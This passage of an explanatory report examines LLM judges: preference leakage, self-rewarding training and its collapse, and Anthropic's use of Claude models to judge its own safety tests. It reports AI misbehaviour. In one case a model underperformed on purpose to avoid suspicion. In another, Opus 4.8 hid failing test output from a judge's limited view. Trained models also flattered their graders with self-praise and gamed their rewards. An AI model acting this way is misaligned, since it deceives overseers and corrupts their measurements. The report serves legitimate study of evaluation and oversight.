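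Li and colleagues tested remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the judge, and the student models included Vicuna and Alpaca, two early open models. They counted how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. A result of zero would mean that GPT-4's errors favoured neither side.

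| Remedy | Remaining bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one general estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtracting an estimate from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy helped much. The evaluator needs a separate set of comparisons to estimate the bias and has to know which answers come from the judge's student, so the remedy is of little use against an undisclosed link.

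### What the score leaves open

A positive preference leakage score does not prove favouritism, because judges can also differ in skill. Suppose GPT-4o's student gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons. GPT-4o judges accurately and gives it 60% of the wins, while Gemini can't tell which answers are better and gives it 50%. The score is about 10%, although neither judge favours its own student. Human verdicts can distinguish between the two explanations, but Li and colleagues collected them for only 100 questions in this experiment.

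Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, where people vote. It ranked GPT-4 itself one place higher. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that leakage can matter more than self-preference, but a difference of a third of a place, based on four models, is too small to support that.

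The judges in these experiments are also old. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, looked for the effect with newer ones. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 training examples for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The researchers trained two small models on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol grade the results on seven measures. If a Claude judge favours models trained on more Claude-written text, Claude's grades should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew.

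It did not do so consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in correctness grew by 0.109 for one student and shrank by 0.053 for the other. None of the seven measures clearly moved in the predicted direction for both students.

This null result is useful but doesn't rule out leakage. Both students learned only from Claude's text at every training set size, so if 1,000 examples already produced the full effect, adding more would not show it. The GPT judge was an outlier on several measures, and no dental expert graded the answers. Both judges also marked correctness against reference answers that Claude had written, so replacing the judge did not remove Claude from the grading.

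### Which documents to ask for

Developers often have a reason not to disclose their training data. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, so a developer that disclosed doing this would be admitting to a breach.

Even open projects can be hard to trace. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that searches papers, code and data descriptions for the models and datasets behind a release, then repeats the search for each one it finds. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies that passed a check against the cited sources. ModSleuth runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, and another Claude model did most of the checking, so the count depends on related models, though each entry comes with sources that a person can read.

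One of the four, the research assistant DR Tulu, shows why evaluators need to read beyond a paper's main text. The main text attributes the training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions further data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An evaluator who read only the main text could have chosen a Claude judge, believing it was unrelated to the training data. In another case, training scripts helped to show that Qwen3-32B had both generated data for the model Olmo 3 and judged Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning.

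An evaluator should therefore ask the developer for:

- the full technical report, including appendices, and the model card, a short public description of the model;
- the description of every fine-tuning dataset, and of the datasets from which it was made;
- the training scripts, configuration files and data-preparation code, which often name models that the prose leaves out;
- the name and version of every model that wrote, rewrote, filtered or scored training data, and of any model that wrote the reference answers used for grading.

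Adhikesaven and colleagues stress that such a search finds only declared links, so a model with a short list may just have a less open developer. Pre-training data is the hardest part to check because web text now includes output from many models. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a system with separate judges for training and evaluation, but concedes that "leakage-free" applies only to its experimental framework, not to pre-training.

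### Testing for a teacher without the documents

Several new methods try to identify a student model's teacher from the student's behaviour. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They measure how much more likely the newer version is to produce each suspected teacher's answers, and pick the teacher with the largest increase. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students they trained for the main test, and for seven public models that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

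The signal appeared after only 32 training examples, so the smallest training set in the dental study could easily have been large enough to pass on Claude's manner. But the method needs the model's word probabilities and a suitable earlier version. Accuracy fell to zero when Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers without its reasoning, which is hidden in many commercial models.

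*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only text to identify a student model's teacher. SCOUT replaces words with their grammatical roles, counts short sequences such as "adjective, noun, verb", and checks which suspected teacher's sequence counts are unusually close to the student's. It traced all 12 public models descended from DeepSeek-R1's students back to DeepSeek-R1, even though other groups had trained them further. In separate tests on two groups of 19 new students, it identified the teacher of 18 students trained on maths and 15 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list of suspects, SCOUT named no other model in either group.

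SCOUT can only pick from the list of suspected teacher models it receives, and it becomes much less accurate when that list includes models closely related to the real teacher. Jang and colleagues also warn that failing to find a teacher doesn't show that there was none.

A model's owner can prepare for such a test by adding a watermark, a slight statistical bias in the model's choice of words. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that student models trained on watermarked text carry a detectable trace of the watermark. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), this kind of evidence is weaker if the text is rewritten before training or if the student is fine-tuned further afterward. An outside evaluator would also need the owner's help to run the test.

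Another approach is to look for shared mistakes, which matter to an evaluator even if their cause is unknown. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models on questions with known answers. If two models each fail 10% of a set of easy questions and their errors are independent, both should fail the same question about 1% of the time. A much higher share, or frequent agreement on the same wrong option, suggests that their errors are not independent. In pairs with more overlap, the judge also tended to wrongly approve more of the candidate's answers, with correlations of about 0.5. Overlap does not prove distillation, since both models may have learned the error from the same web page.

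### Swapping in an unrelated judge

An evaluator can run the simplest test without any access to the model's weights or training data. It takes a second judge with no known link to the candidate, and at least one comparison model with no known link to either judge. Both judges grade the same outputs under the same instructions. An invented example:

| | Candidate | Comparison model | Candidate's lead |
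|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected judge | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| Unrelated judge | 70 | 69 | 1 |

The candidate's score drops by 12 points under the second judge. The comparison model also loses 5 points, so 5 of the candidate's 12 could be due to the second judge being stricter. The candidate's lead still shrinks by 7 points when the judge changes, which is a reason to ask the developer about the training data again and to run SCOUT with the suspected judge on the list of teachers.

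The second judge may also be the worse one, as in the example where Gemini could not tell two answers apart. To check this, the evaluator can have people grade the answers on which the judges disagree, without telling them which model wrote each one, or use ground truth where it exists. If the suspected judge's extra approvals are mostly wrong, and it makes fewer such mistakes on equally weak answers from the comparison model, leakage becomes the more likely explanation. A third judge from another developer helps show which of the first two is unusual. If the candidate's lead stays the same under every judge, the result is reassuring only as far as the judges are independent, because a teacher they all share would raise the candidate's score with each of them.

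## When a model's own verdicts become its training signal

In self-rewarding training, each batch of verdicts changes the model, which then writes the next batch of answers and usually judges them too.

### One round, step by step

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the method that later work builds on. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Each round then went as follows:

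1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion it meets, such as relevance or clarity. It does this three times and averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
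5. Direct preference optimisation makes the winner of each pair more likely and the loser less likely.
6. The updated model begins the next round as both writer and judge.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Training on good answers alone, without pairing them with worse ones, did not help. Other versions of the method skip the pairs and use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

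Training on a model's verdicts is an older idea. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model gave feedback on answers and refined them. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the results, froze it and used it to train the language model. A frozen reward model can't drift along with the model it judges, but it can't improve either. Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that improves, so they had one model both write answers and judge them.

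Meta-Rewarding, also from 2024, gives the model a third job, judging its own judgments, and uses those verdicts to train it to judge better. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this was done because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit. The method also corrects for judges' preference for long answers. But one model still does all three jobs, so a false belief can affect the answer, the grade and the check on the grade.

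### What improved, and who judged it

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of self-rewarding after the initial fine-tuning. Some of their measurements depend on a judge model and others on fixed answers or human rankings:

| Measure | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
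| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4's judgments clearly favored the later models. In direct comparisons, it chose the model from the first round in 55.5% of cases and its predecessor in 11.7%, with the rest ties. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and ranked the models in the same order. So the gains also appeared when the model wasn't grading itself. The training process also relied partly on an outside model, because Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model during training and helped decide when to stop.

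But the answers had more than doubled in length, and judges often mistake length for quality. Yuan and colleagues say this may account for some of the gain. On the three tests with fixed answers in the table, scores fell by 2.6 to 4.4 points. The researchers had expected little change or a small drop because their training prompts had little to do with such questions. That explanation is plausible, but there is still no sign that the model knew more, even though people and GPT-4 preferred its answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics and has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead.

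The model became a slightly better judge, improving by 3 percentage points over two rounds. The grading examples that the researchers had filtered with human rankings helped far more, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the model had graded any of its own work for training.

### How a small lean compounds

Suppose a model writes half its answers as lists and half as paragraphs, and every answer is correct. As a judge, it accepts 60% of the lists and 50% of the paragraphs. The developer trains the next version on the accepted answers.

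Out of 100 lists and 100 paragraphs, 60 lists and 50 paragraphs survive, so the next version writes lists 54.5% of the time. The odds of a list (the number of lists for each paragraph) have grown by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2. They grow by the same factor in every round:

odds after k rounds = starting odds × 1.2^k

| Round | Share of lists | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
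| Start | 50.0% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 55.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 58.6% | 100% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 59.7% | 100% |

After ten rounds, 86% of the outputs are lists, but no answer is any better. The acceptance rate rises steadily, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model was improving.

The example assumes that each version reproduces exactly the mix of answers the judge accepted, that the judge's two acceptance rates never change, and that nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point. Real training satisfies this only roughly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a similar rule for reinforcement learning in which favoured answers earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its latest version. If p is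 the share of favoured answers, a fully trained round changes the odds like this:

new odds = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

A β of about 5.5 gives the factor of 1.2, and a weaker penalty gives a larger factor. In practice, a single update produces only part of this shift. The penalty's reference point matters more than its strength. If the penalty measures distance from the original model instead of the latest version, a constant bias can multiply the odds only once, however long training lasts.

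The same arithmetic applies when one kind of answer is right and the other wrong. Suppose a model answers half the time that salt melts ice at any temperature, and half the time that it stops working in severe cold. If the judge accepts 60% of the true answers and 50% of the false ones, ten rounds raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 86%. If those acceptance rates are swapped, accuracy falls to 14%. A judge only slightly better than chance could therefore make a model much more accurate.

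Journals have no feedback loop this direct. Hyung-In Moon's forged reviews got his papers published, but each review affected only one paper and didn't change what he knew when he wrote the next. Once the fraud came out, journals could retract the 28 papers. A developer has to return to a version of the model saved before the bad training rounds and repeat all the training since, which is a good reason to save a version every round.

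Bad papers affect later work because other researchers read them, and language models may learn from them too. So a model can end up learning from its own text even when no judge selected that text. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, studied this in an idealised setting where a program must learn to produce valid new examples of an unknown language. They proved that the replayed text does no harm when a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language, but can make weaker kinds of success impossible. Learning from its own output can therefore carry risks for a model even without a verdict.

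### Why self-rewarding might work

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical account of why the loop can settle down instead of falling apart. They replace the written grade with something simpler. Write π_t(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x after t rounds. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of that probability:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

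An answer scores highly if the model was already likely to write it. The result also uses four other quantities:

- κ₀ measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer. A model that gives its favourite answer half the time has κ₀ = 2, and one that gives it 1% of the time has κ₀ = 100.
- c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round.
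- γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the favourite answer and the runner-up.
- n is the number of training examples per round.

Fu and colleagues assume that c and γ stay above zero throughout, that training can reach the best model for its objective, and that a setting controlling how far each round moves the model is small enough for the amount of data. Then, with high probability, the share of prompts on which the model is at most 1 − δ sure of its favourite answer after T rounds is no more than about

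1 / (γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

leaving out constants and logarithms. Four times as many examples per round roughly halve the bound. The second term in the brackets, which reflects a poor start, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail on a large share of prompts if the model starts out very unsure, and conclude that repetition is what rescues it.

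Repetition may matter less than they suggest. By definition, c is no larger than the starting probability of any favourite answer, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the second term cannot exceed the first. More rounds can therefore at most halve the expression in brackets.

A larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident in its top-ranked answer, not that the answer is correct. A model that becomes 99% sure of the false claim that salt works in any cold still satisfies the guarantee. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as bringing the model into agreement with itself, before any outside standard comes in.

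A better argument that the loop can lead to correct answers is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding a way to combine 4, 6 and 7 to make 34, for example, takes some trial and error, but checking that 4 × 7 + 6 = 34 takes one line of arithmetic. A model that solves few such puzzles may still recognise a solution, and then its verdicts contain information that its answers lack.

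He and colleagues tested this on 4,000 such puzzles, known as Countdown. Two small Qwen3 models wrote solutions and then judged them right or wrong. Their true accuracy kept rising and ended well above that of models rewarded for confidence. About 200 steps into training, the verdicts became less accurate as the models began to exploit their own judging, but the verdicts' accuracy then recovered.

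The result depended on how well the model could follow judging instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction training improved with one wording of the instructions but not with another. An instruction-trained version started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with both wordings. A developer who tries self-rewarding should test the judge on answers with known verdicts before the first round of training.

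Countdown is close to an ideal case for self-grading because the check is mechanical. Checking a medical explanation for a false claim takes much the same knowledge as writing it correctly, and judge models tend to accept the mistakes they make themselves. The argument that checking is easier than writing is therefore weakest for the open-ended requests that developers most want judge models to grade.

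### When agreement is the reward

Many recent methods don't use a written verdict. In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, the most common answer counts as correct, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward. Other methods reward the model for confidence in each word it writes. Entropy rewards penalise uncertainty about the next word, and self-certainty rewards favour predictions far from an even spread over all possible words.

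These methods don't ask the model to assess anything, so their results only partly apply to training with written grades. They are still useful evidence because the reward comes entirely from the model, and researchers mostly test them on maths, where they can compare that reward with the correct answers.

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models with each of the three rewards on two collections of maths questions, MATH (7,500 questions) and DAPO-14k (about 14,100). Accuracy on separate test questions rose quickly and then collapsed for all three rewards on both collections.

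One example shows how majority voting went wrong. The model worked through the fractions correctly and wrote 109 + 33 = 142, which was the right answer, but then gave its final answer as 0. If every attempt at every question ends in 0, the attempts all agree and earn the full reward. The model trained on entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit, because repeated text is easy to predict.

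The reported scores look milder than the training curves. These are for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k:

| Source of the reward | Harder maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| Entropy | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Majority vote of a slowly changing copy | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| Ground truth | 83.6% | 85.1% |

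Most of the scores beat the starting model, so they probably come from versions saved before the worst of the collapse. The jumps on school maths overstate what the models learned. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from such rewards to learning the expected answer format. A model that scores 71% on harder problems also presumably knew more school maths than a score of 26% suggests.

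Zhang and colleagues' main remedy is to have a second, slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, do the voting. At each step, the teacher keeps at least 99% of its old weights and takes the rest from the model in training. If that model starts answering 0 to everything, the teacher's votes don't change at once, so the trick gets no reward. Training stayed stable on both collections. Freezing the teacher completely worked less well, because its votes never improved. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the school maths score was 88.4% with a frozen teacher and 94.0% with a slowly changing one.

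A different remedy was to reward answers that matched the majority answer to a reworded version of the question. This prevented collapse on MATH but not on DAPO-14k.

Better settings alone don't seem to solve the problem. He et al. tuned five such rewards on a small Qwen3 model, varying the batch size, the number of attempts per question and other settings. Nearly every combination eventually degraded. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions.

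### Why some runs improve and others collapse

The answers a model prefers before training largely determine what these rewards can achieve. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. On 22 of them, it only became surer of the answer it had initially preferred, right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

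An invented example shows how this can raise a score. A model answers 100 questions many times each. On 70 of them, the right answer is the most common and appears in 60% of attempts. On the other 30, a wrong answer is the most common, and the right one appears in 30% of attempts. On average, 51% of attempts are right. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. The model has not learned to solve any new question, and it has lost the right answers it sometimes gave to the other 30. If the right answer had been the most common on only 40 questions, accuracy would have fallen from 42% to 40%.

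This explains the rise and a ceiling, but not why a model would answer 0 to everything. That probably happens because all the questions share one set of weights, so training the model to agree with itself on one question also changes its answers to the others. A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself on every question.

The effect of training set size fits this explanation. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on question sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. With few questions, the model could memorise its preferred answers without changing much else. It moved half as far from its starting point with 32 questions as with 512.

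In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 32 questions chosen because its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its scores on two separate maths competitions still improved, although nearly every reward it received was for a wrong answer. A better benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the verdicts used in training were right.

Starting models also differ in how long their rewards keep matching ground truth. He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards matched. Under deliberately harsh settings, this ranged from step 14 to step 195 across seven models, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with ground truth. The researchers recommend this measurement as an inexpensive way to choose a model to train. It requires labelled answers to check the rewards against, although they say it doesn't. Labelled answers would be worth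 having anyway, because the model's own reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

Rewarding variety can also delay or prevent collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large that reward has to be. Suppose seven of eight attempts give answer A and one gives B. Majority voting gives each A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Each attempt also gets a bonus of b × log(8/k), where k is the number of attempts that gave the same answer. B then gets b × log 8, and each A gets 1 + b × log(8/7). B's reward is larger when b × log 7 is greater than 1, so b must exceed about 0.51. Many training programs rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, and a bonus added after that step has to be two to three times as large.

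The prediction held in a test on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Among the problems that started with a real mix of answers, 66% to 79% ended with almost all attempts giving the same answer when there was no bonus, compared with at most 2% when b was 0.6.

Which run was better depends on how the developer will use the model. A single attempt was right 35.4% of the time before training, 48.1% after training without the bonus, and 36.5% after training with it. But with the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right for 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. When a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 attempts, the untrained model did best, at 60.3%, compared with 56.9% for training with the bonus and 52.6% without. The test used one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

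Rewarding variety can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't move that answer ahead of a more common wrong one. Hwang and Hwang prove, for a simplified model of a single question, that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. If the most common answer is wrong at the start, showing that it is wrong takes evidence other than agreement.

### Learning to flatter the judge

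Written verdicts have a further problem because the candidate's text can influence the judge. Developers have begun to report on using such verdicts as rewards. He and colleagues note that DeepSeek used a model's checks of its own proofs as a reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 in 2025. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes what went wrong with a judge model's scores.

Qwen-AgentWorld predicts how a computer will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average, multiplied by 5, gave a reward of up to 25. The model being trained began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose,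 but its predictions were no more faithful to the real computer.

The team made three changes:

- For some of the training data, a program checked the prediction and gave it 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- New instructions told the judge which parts of an output have only one correct value. The judge had to match those parts exactly, so praise in them earned nothing.
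- Software passed only the marked prediction to the judge and removed the candidate's reasoning, where it could also have praised itself.

The program's check alone probably could not have stopped the flattery. If the ratio weights the two scores directly, praise that lifts the judge's average from 3 to 4 adds 4.5 points, while failing the check subtracts 2.5, so the candidate would still gain overall. Limiting what the judge sees and what it may give credit for addresses the praise more directly.

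The team also tried rewarding predictions that the judge accepted as possible output from a real computer. Training hardly progressed, because the judge often rejected predictions that were almost identical to the real output.

In October, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reported similar behaviour in a model trained with a rubric-based reward. Of its 541 answers to a test of following instructions, 133 ended with a summary or an assessment of the answer, and 56 of those claimed that the answer met the requirements. Before training, the figures were 10 and 1. The additions hurt the model's accuracy, since a closing remark can break an instruction that the rest of the answer follows. The trained model failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. Its accuracy was 12 points higher under a more lenient check, which also tried each answer without its first or last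 line and without bold type.

A second rubric-based reward in the same study produced only 17 such endings and one claim of success, so rubrics don't always teach a model to praise itself. The problem can arise with any judge that an answer's wording can sway, even one unrelated to the candidate.

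## When a developer's models help judge its own safety tests

If a flawed judge spoils a round of training, the developer may still catch the damage when it tests the finished model. But safety tests are often the last check before release, and models now do much of the judging in those tests too. If a judge misses bad behaviour at this stage, the results can mislead customers and governments as well as the developer.

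Anthropic has published enough about its methods for outsiders to examine them. It issues a system card with each major model, a report, often more than 200 pages long, on the model's abilities, safety tests and known faults.

### Claude models at each step of the tests

Anthropic's broadest safety test is its automated behavioural audit. An investigator model receives a description of a scenario, such as an attempt at misuse. It plays the user and either invents the results of the candidate model's actions or connects the candidate to an isolated computer. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the candidate on several dozen traits, including deception and recklessness.

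The table draws on Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Candidate | Task | Amount | Claude model that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Scoring conduct against Anthropic's written principles for Claude | About 1,000 conversations | Opus 4.6 |
| Mythos Preview | Looking for deliberate underperformance | 1,000 transcripts | Sonnet 4.6 |
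| Opus 4.8 (May) | Summarising and rating transcripts from training | Several hundred thousand | Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | Probing the candidate in the audit | About 2,600 sessions | Mythos Preview, and a version of Opus 4.7 without training to refuse harmful requests |
| Opus 4.8 | Looking for deliberate underperformance | 780 transcripts | Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Probing and judging in the audit | About 4,100 sessions | Mythos 5, with a version lacking refusal training as a second investigator |

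Anthropic uses models to help judge its safety tests because the tests produce more transcripts than experts can read. Its assessment of Opus 4.8 generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts and took over a hundred hours of experts' time. Reading 50,000 transcripts in 100 hours would allow about seven seconds for each, so the experts read hundreds or thousands.

To check for deliberate underperformance, a researcher read every transcript that the judge rated above 1 out of 10 for signs of it, or above 3 for any other concern. For Mythos Preview, the researcher read 20 of the 1,000 transcripts. In one, the model had found the answers to a test it was taking. It considered submitting near-perfect predictions but chose less accurate ones so that nobody would suspect cheating.

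The low threshold protects against a mildly lenient judge, because people skip a transcript only if the judge finds almost nothing wrong with it. It doesn't help when the judge misses a behaviour entirely. To look for such cases, someone would have to read some of the other 980 transcripts. Even if 100 of those, picked at random, were clean, the judge could still have missed a problem in up to about 3% of the 980.

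A model can also help build the tests used to evaluate it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published earlier in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. The company noted the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the systems meant to measure it. This would be closer to giving an author access to a journal editor's account than to letting the author nominate a reviewer.

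Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 4.8 found a very rare case of the model working around its judge. While Opus 4.8 was writing software, a judge model read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent a message to continue if any tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and concluded that the judge was wrong to reject its work. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the last 400 kilobytes. Using another company's model as the judge would not have solved this problem, because it would have received the same part of the transcript.

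### Whether the name Claude earns a better score

Anthropic recognises that a Claude judge might, deliberately or not, score a model too leniently if it identifies that model as itself or a related model. To test for this, Anthropic used transcripts of an AI agent, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or taking extra permissions. A small Claude model had produced all the transcripts, but Anthropic told the judge in some cases that the author was Claude and in others that it was another leading model. The judge scored the agent's conduct from 0 to 10, and Anthropic compared the average scores under the two labels.

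There were four variants. Anthropic either told the judge that it was Claude itself or left that out, and either let it reason before scoring or did not. The cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 report these results:

| Judge | Extra points for transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially after a reminder that the judge is Claude |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
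| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, not clearly different from zero |
| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4, small but statistically significant |
| Opus 4.8 | Not clearly different from zero in any variant |

Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but seems to have favoured the Claude label more, so a developer can't assume that each release will be fairer than the last. Opus 4.7 also reviewed the training transcripts for Opus 4.8. A 0.4-point bias would probably not hide serious misconduct in those transcripts, but it is a reason to test each new judge before relying on it.

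The design has a real strength. The transcript stays the same under both labels, so its quality can't explain a difference in scores.

What the test detects is favour towards a name. It can't detect a blind spot that the judge and candidate share, because the judge will miss the same problem under either label. An invented example with two transcripts shows the difference:

| What the agent did | Score if labelled Claude | Score if labelled another model | Sound score |
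|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to the user, which the judge recognises as wrong | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Bypassed an approval step, which the judge considers harmless | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The label test measures a bias of 0.2 on the first transcript and none on the second, where the judge's score is six points too high.

The test also leaves out some ways a judge could respond to a related model's writing. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that was not among the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work. In a real audit, the judge reads transcripts from a closely related model, often with no label. A label test won't reveal whether the judge favours familiar writing without identifying its author, as judges did with their own student models in the preference leakage experiments.

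When Opus 4.6 scored Mythos Preview against Anthropic's principles, Anthropic warned that a model may score higher simply because it reasons like its judge. It did not think the judge's biases had a large effect, and cited an earlier self-preference test of Claude judges. But a label test can't settle whether similar reasoning raises the score, because changing the label doesn't change how either model reasons.

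A small average difference can also hide a large bias on a few transcripts. Suppose one transcript in ten contains misconduct and the judge is lenient only on those. An average difference of 0.2 would then mean two extra points on each transcript with misconduct. Anthropic's description of the test does not include the number of transcripts or separate results for those with misconduct.

Some results from the September audit are evidence against simple favouritism. Mythos 5 was the judge, and Anthropic reported more misaligned behaviour from Mythos 5 itself than from either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5 judged all three, as the comparison implies, it gave its own transcripts the worst marks, though the scores don't show whether those marks were low enough. Anthropic also listed seven possible blind spots of the audit, including unrealistic scenarios, very long sessions and languages other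 than English. The list, which is not meant to be complete, does not include a close relationship between judge and candidate.

Anthropic has continued to report on related biases. The September card has a section on self-recognition bias. The card for Anthropic's newest model has one on self-serving bias, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed outside review. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

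### A Claude model reviews the report

Anthropic also has a Claude model review what its staff write about Claude. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the misalignment section to Mythos Preview, an older but more capable Claude model. Mythos Preview could read many of the internal message channels where staff had discussed the tests. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out concerns staff had raised, and asked for a short opinion that the company could publish.

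Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and found no false statements, but it raised three points. The most important concerned a trend that had worried staff. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about ways to satisfy a grader that departed from the task's purpose. The draft concluded that this had not affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview objected that no test specifically looked for training-gaming, in which a model works out what its training rewards and does that instead of what its developer wants.

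Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements of training-gaming would be desirable. But the published card still includes the claim that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior".

Mild criticism is weak evidence of independence, since Hyung-In Moon's forged reviews also suggested a few improvements. The point about training-gaming is stronger evidence because it identifies a specific gap readers can look for in the card. The review also covers material that most outsiders will never see. An outside expert can judge whether the published tests are convincing, but not whether staff had doubts that the report leaves out.

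The task was still narrow, since Mythos Preview compared a draft with what staff had said about the tests. If the staff and their judge models had all missed a problem, the internal discussions would not have mentioned it and the draft would have looked complete.

Anthropic also had to tell the reviewer not to read earlier reviews. Without that instruction, Claude found its review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one, so repeated reviews may not be separate confirmations. Anthropic has since included a section for Claude's review in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and in the September system card.

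### What outside critics dispute

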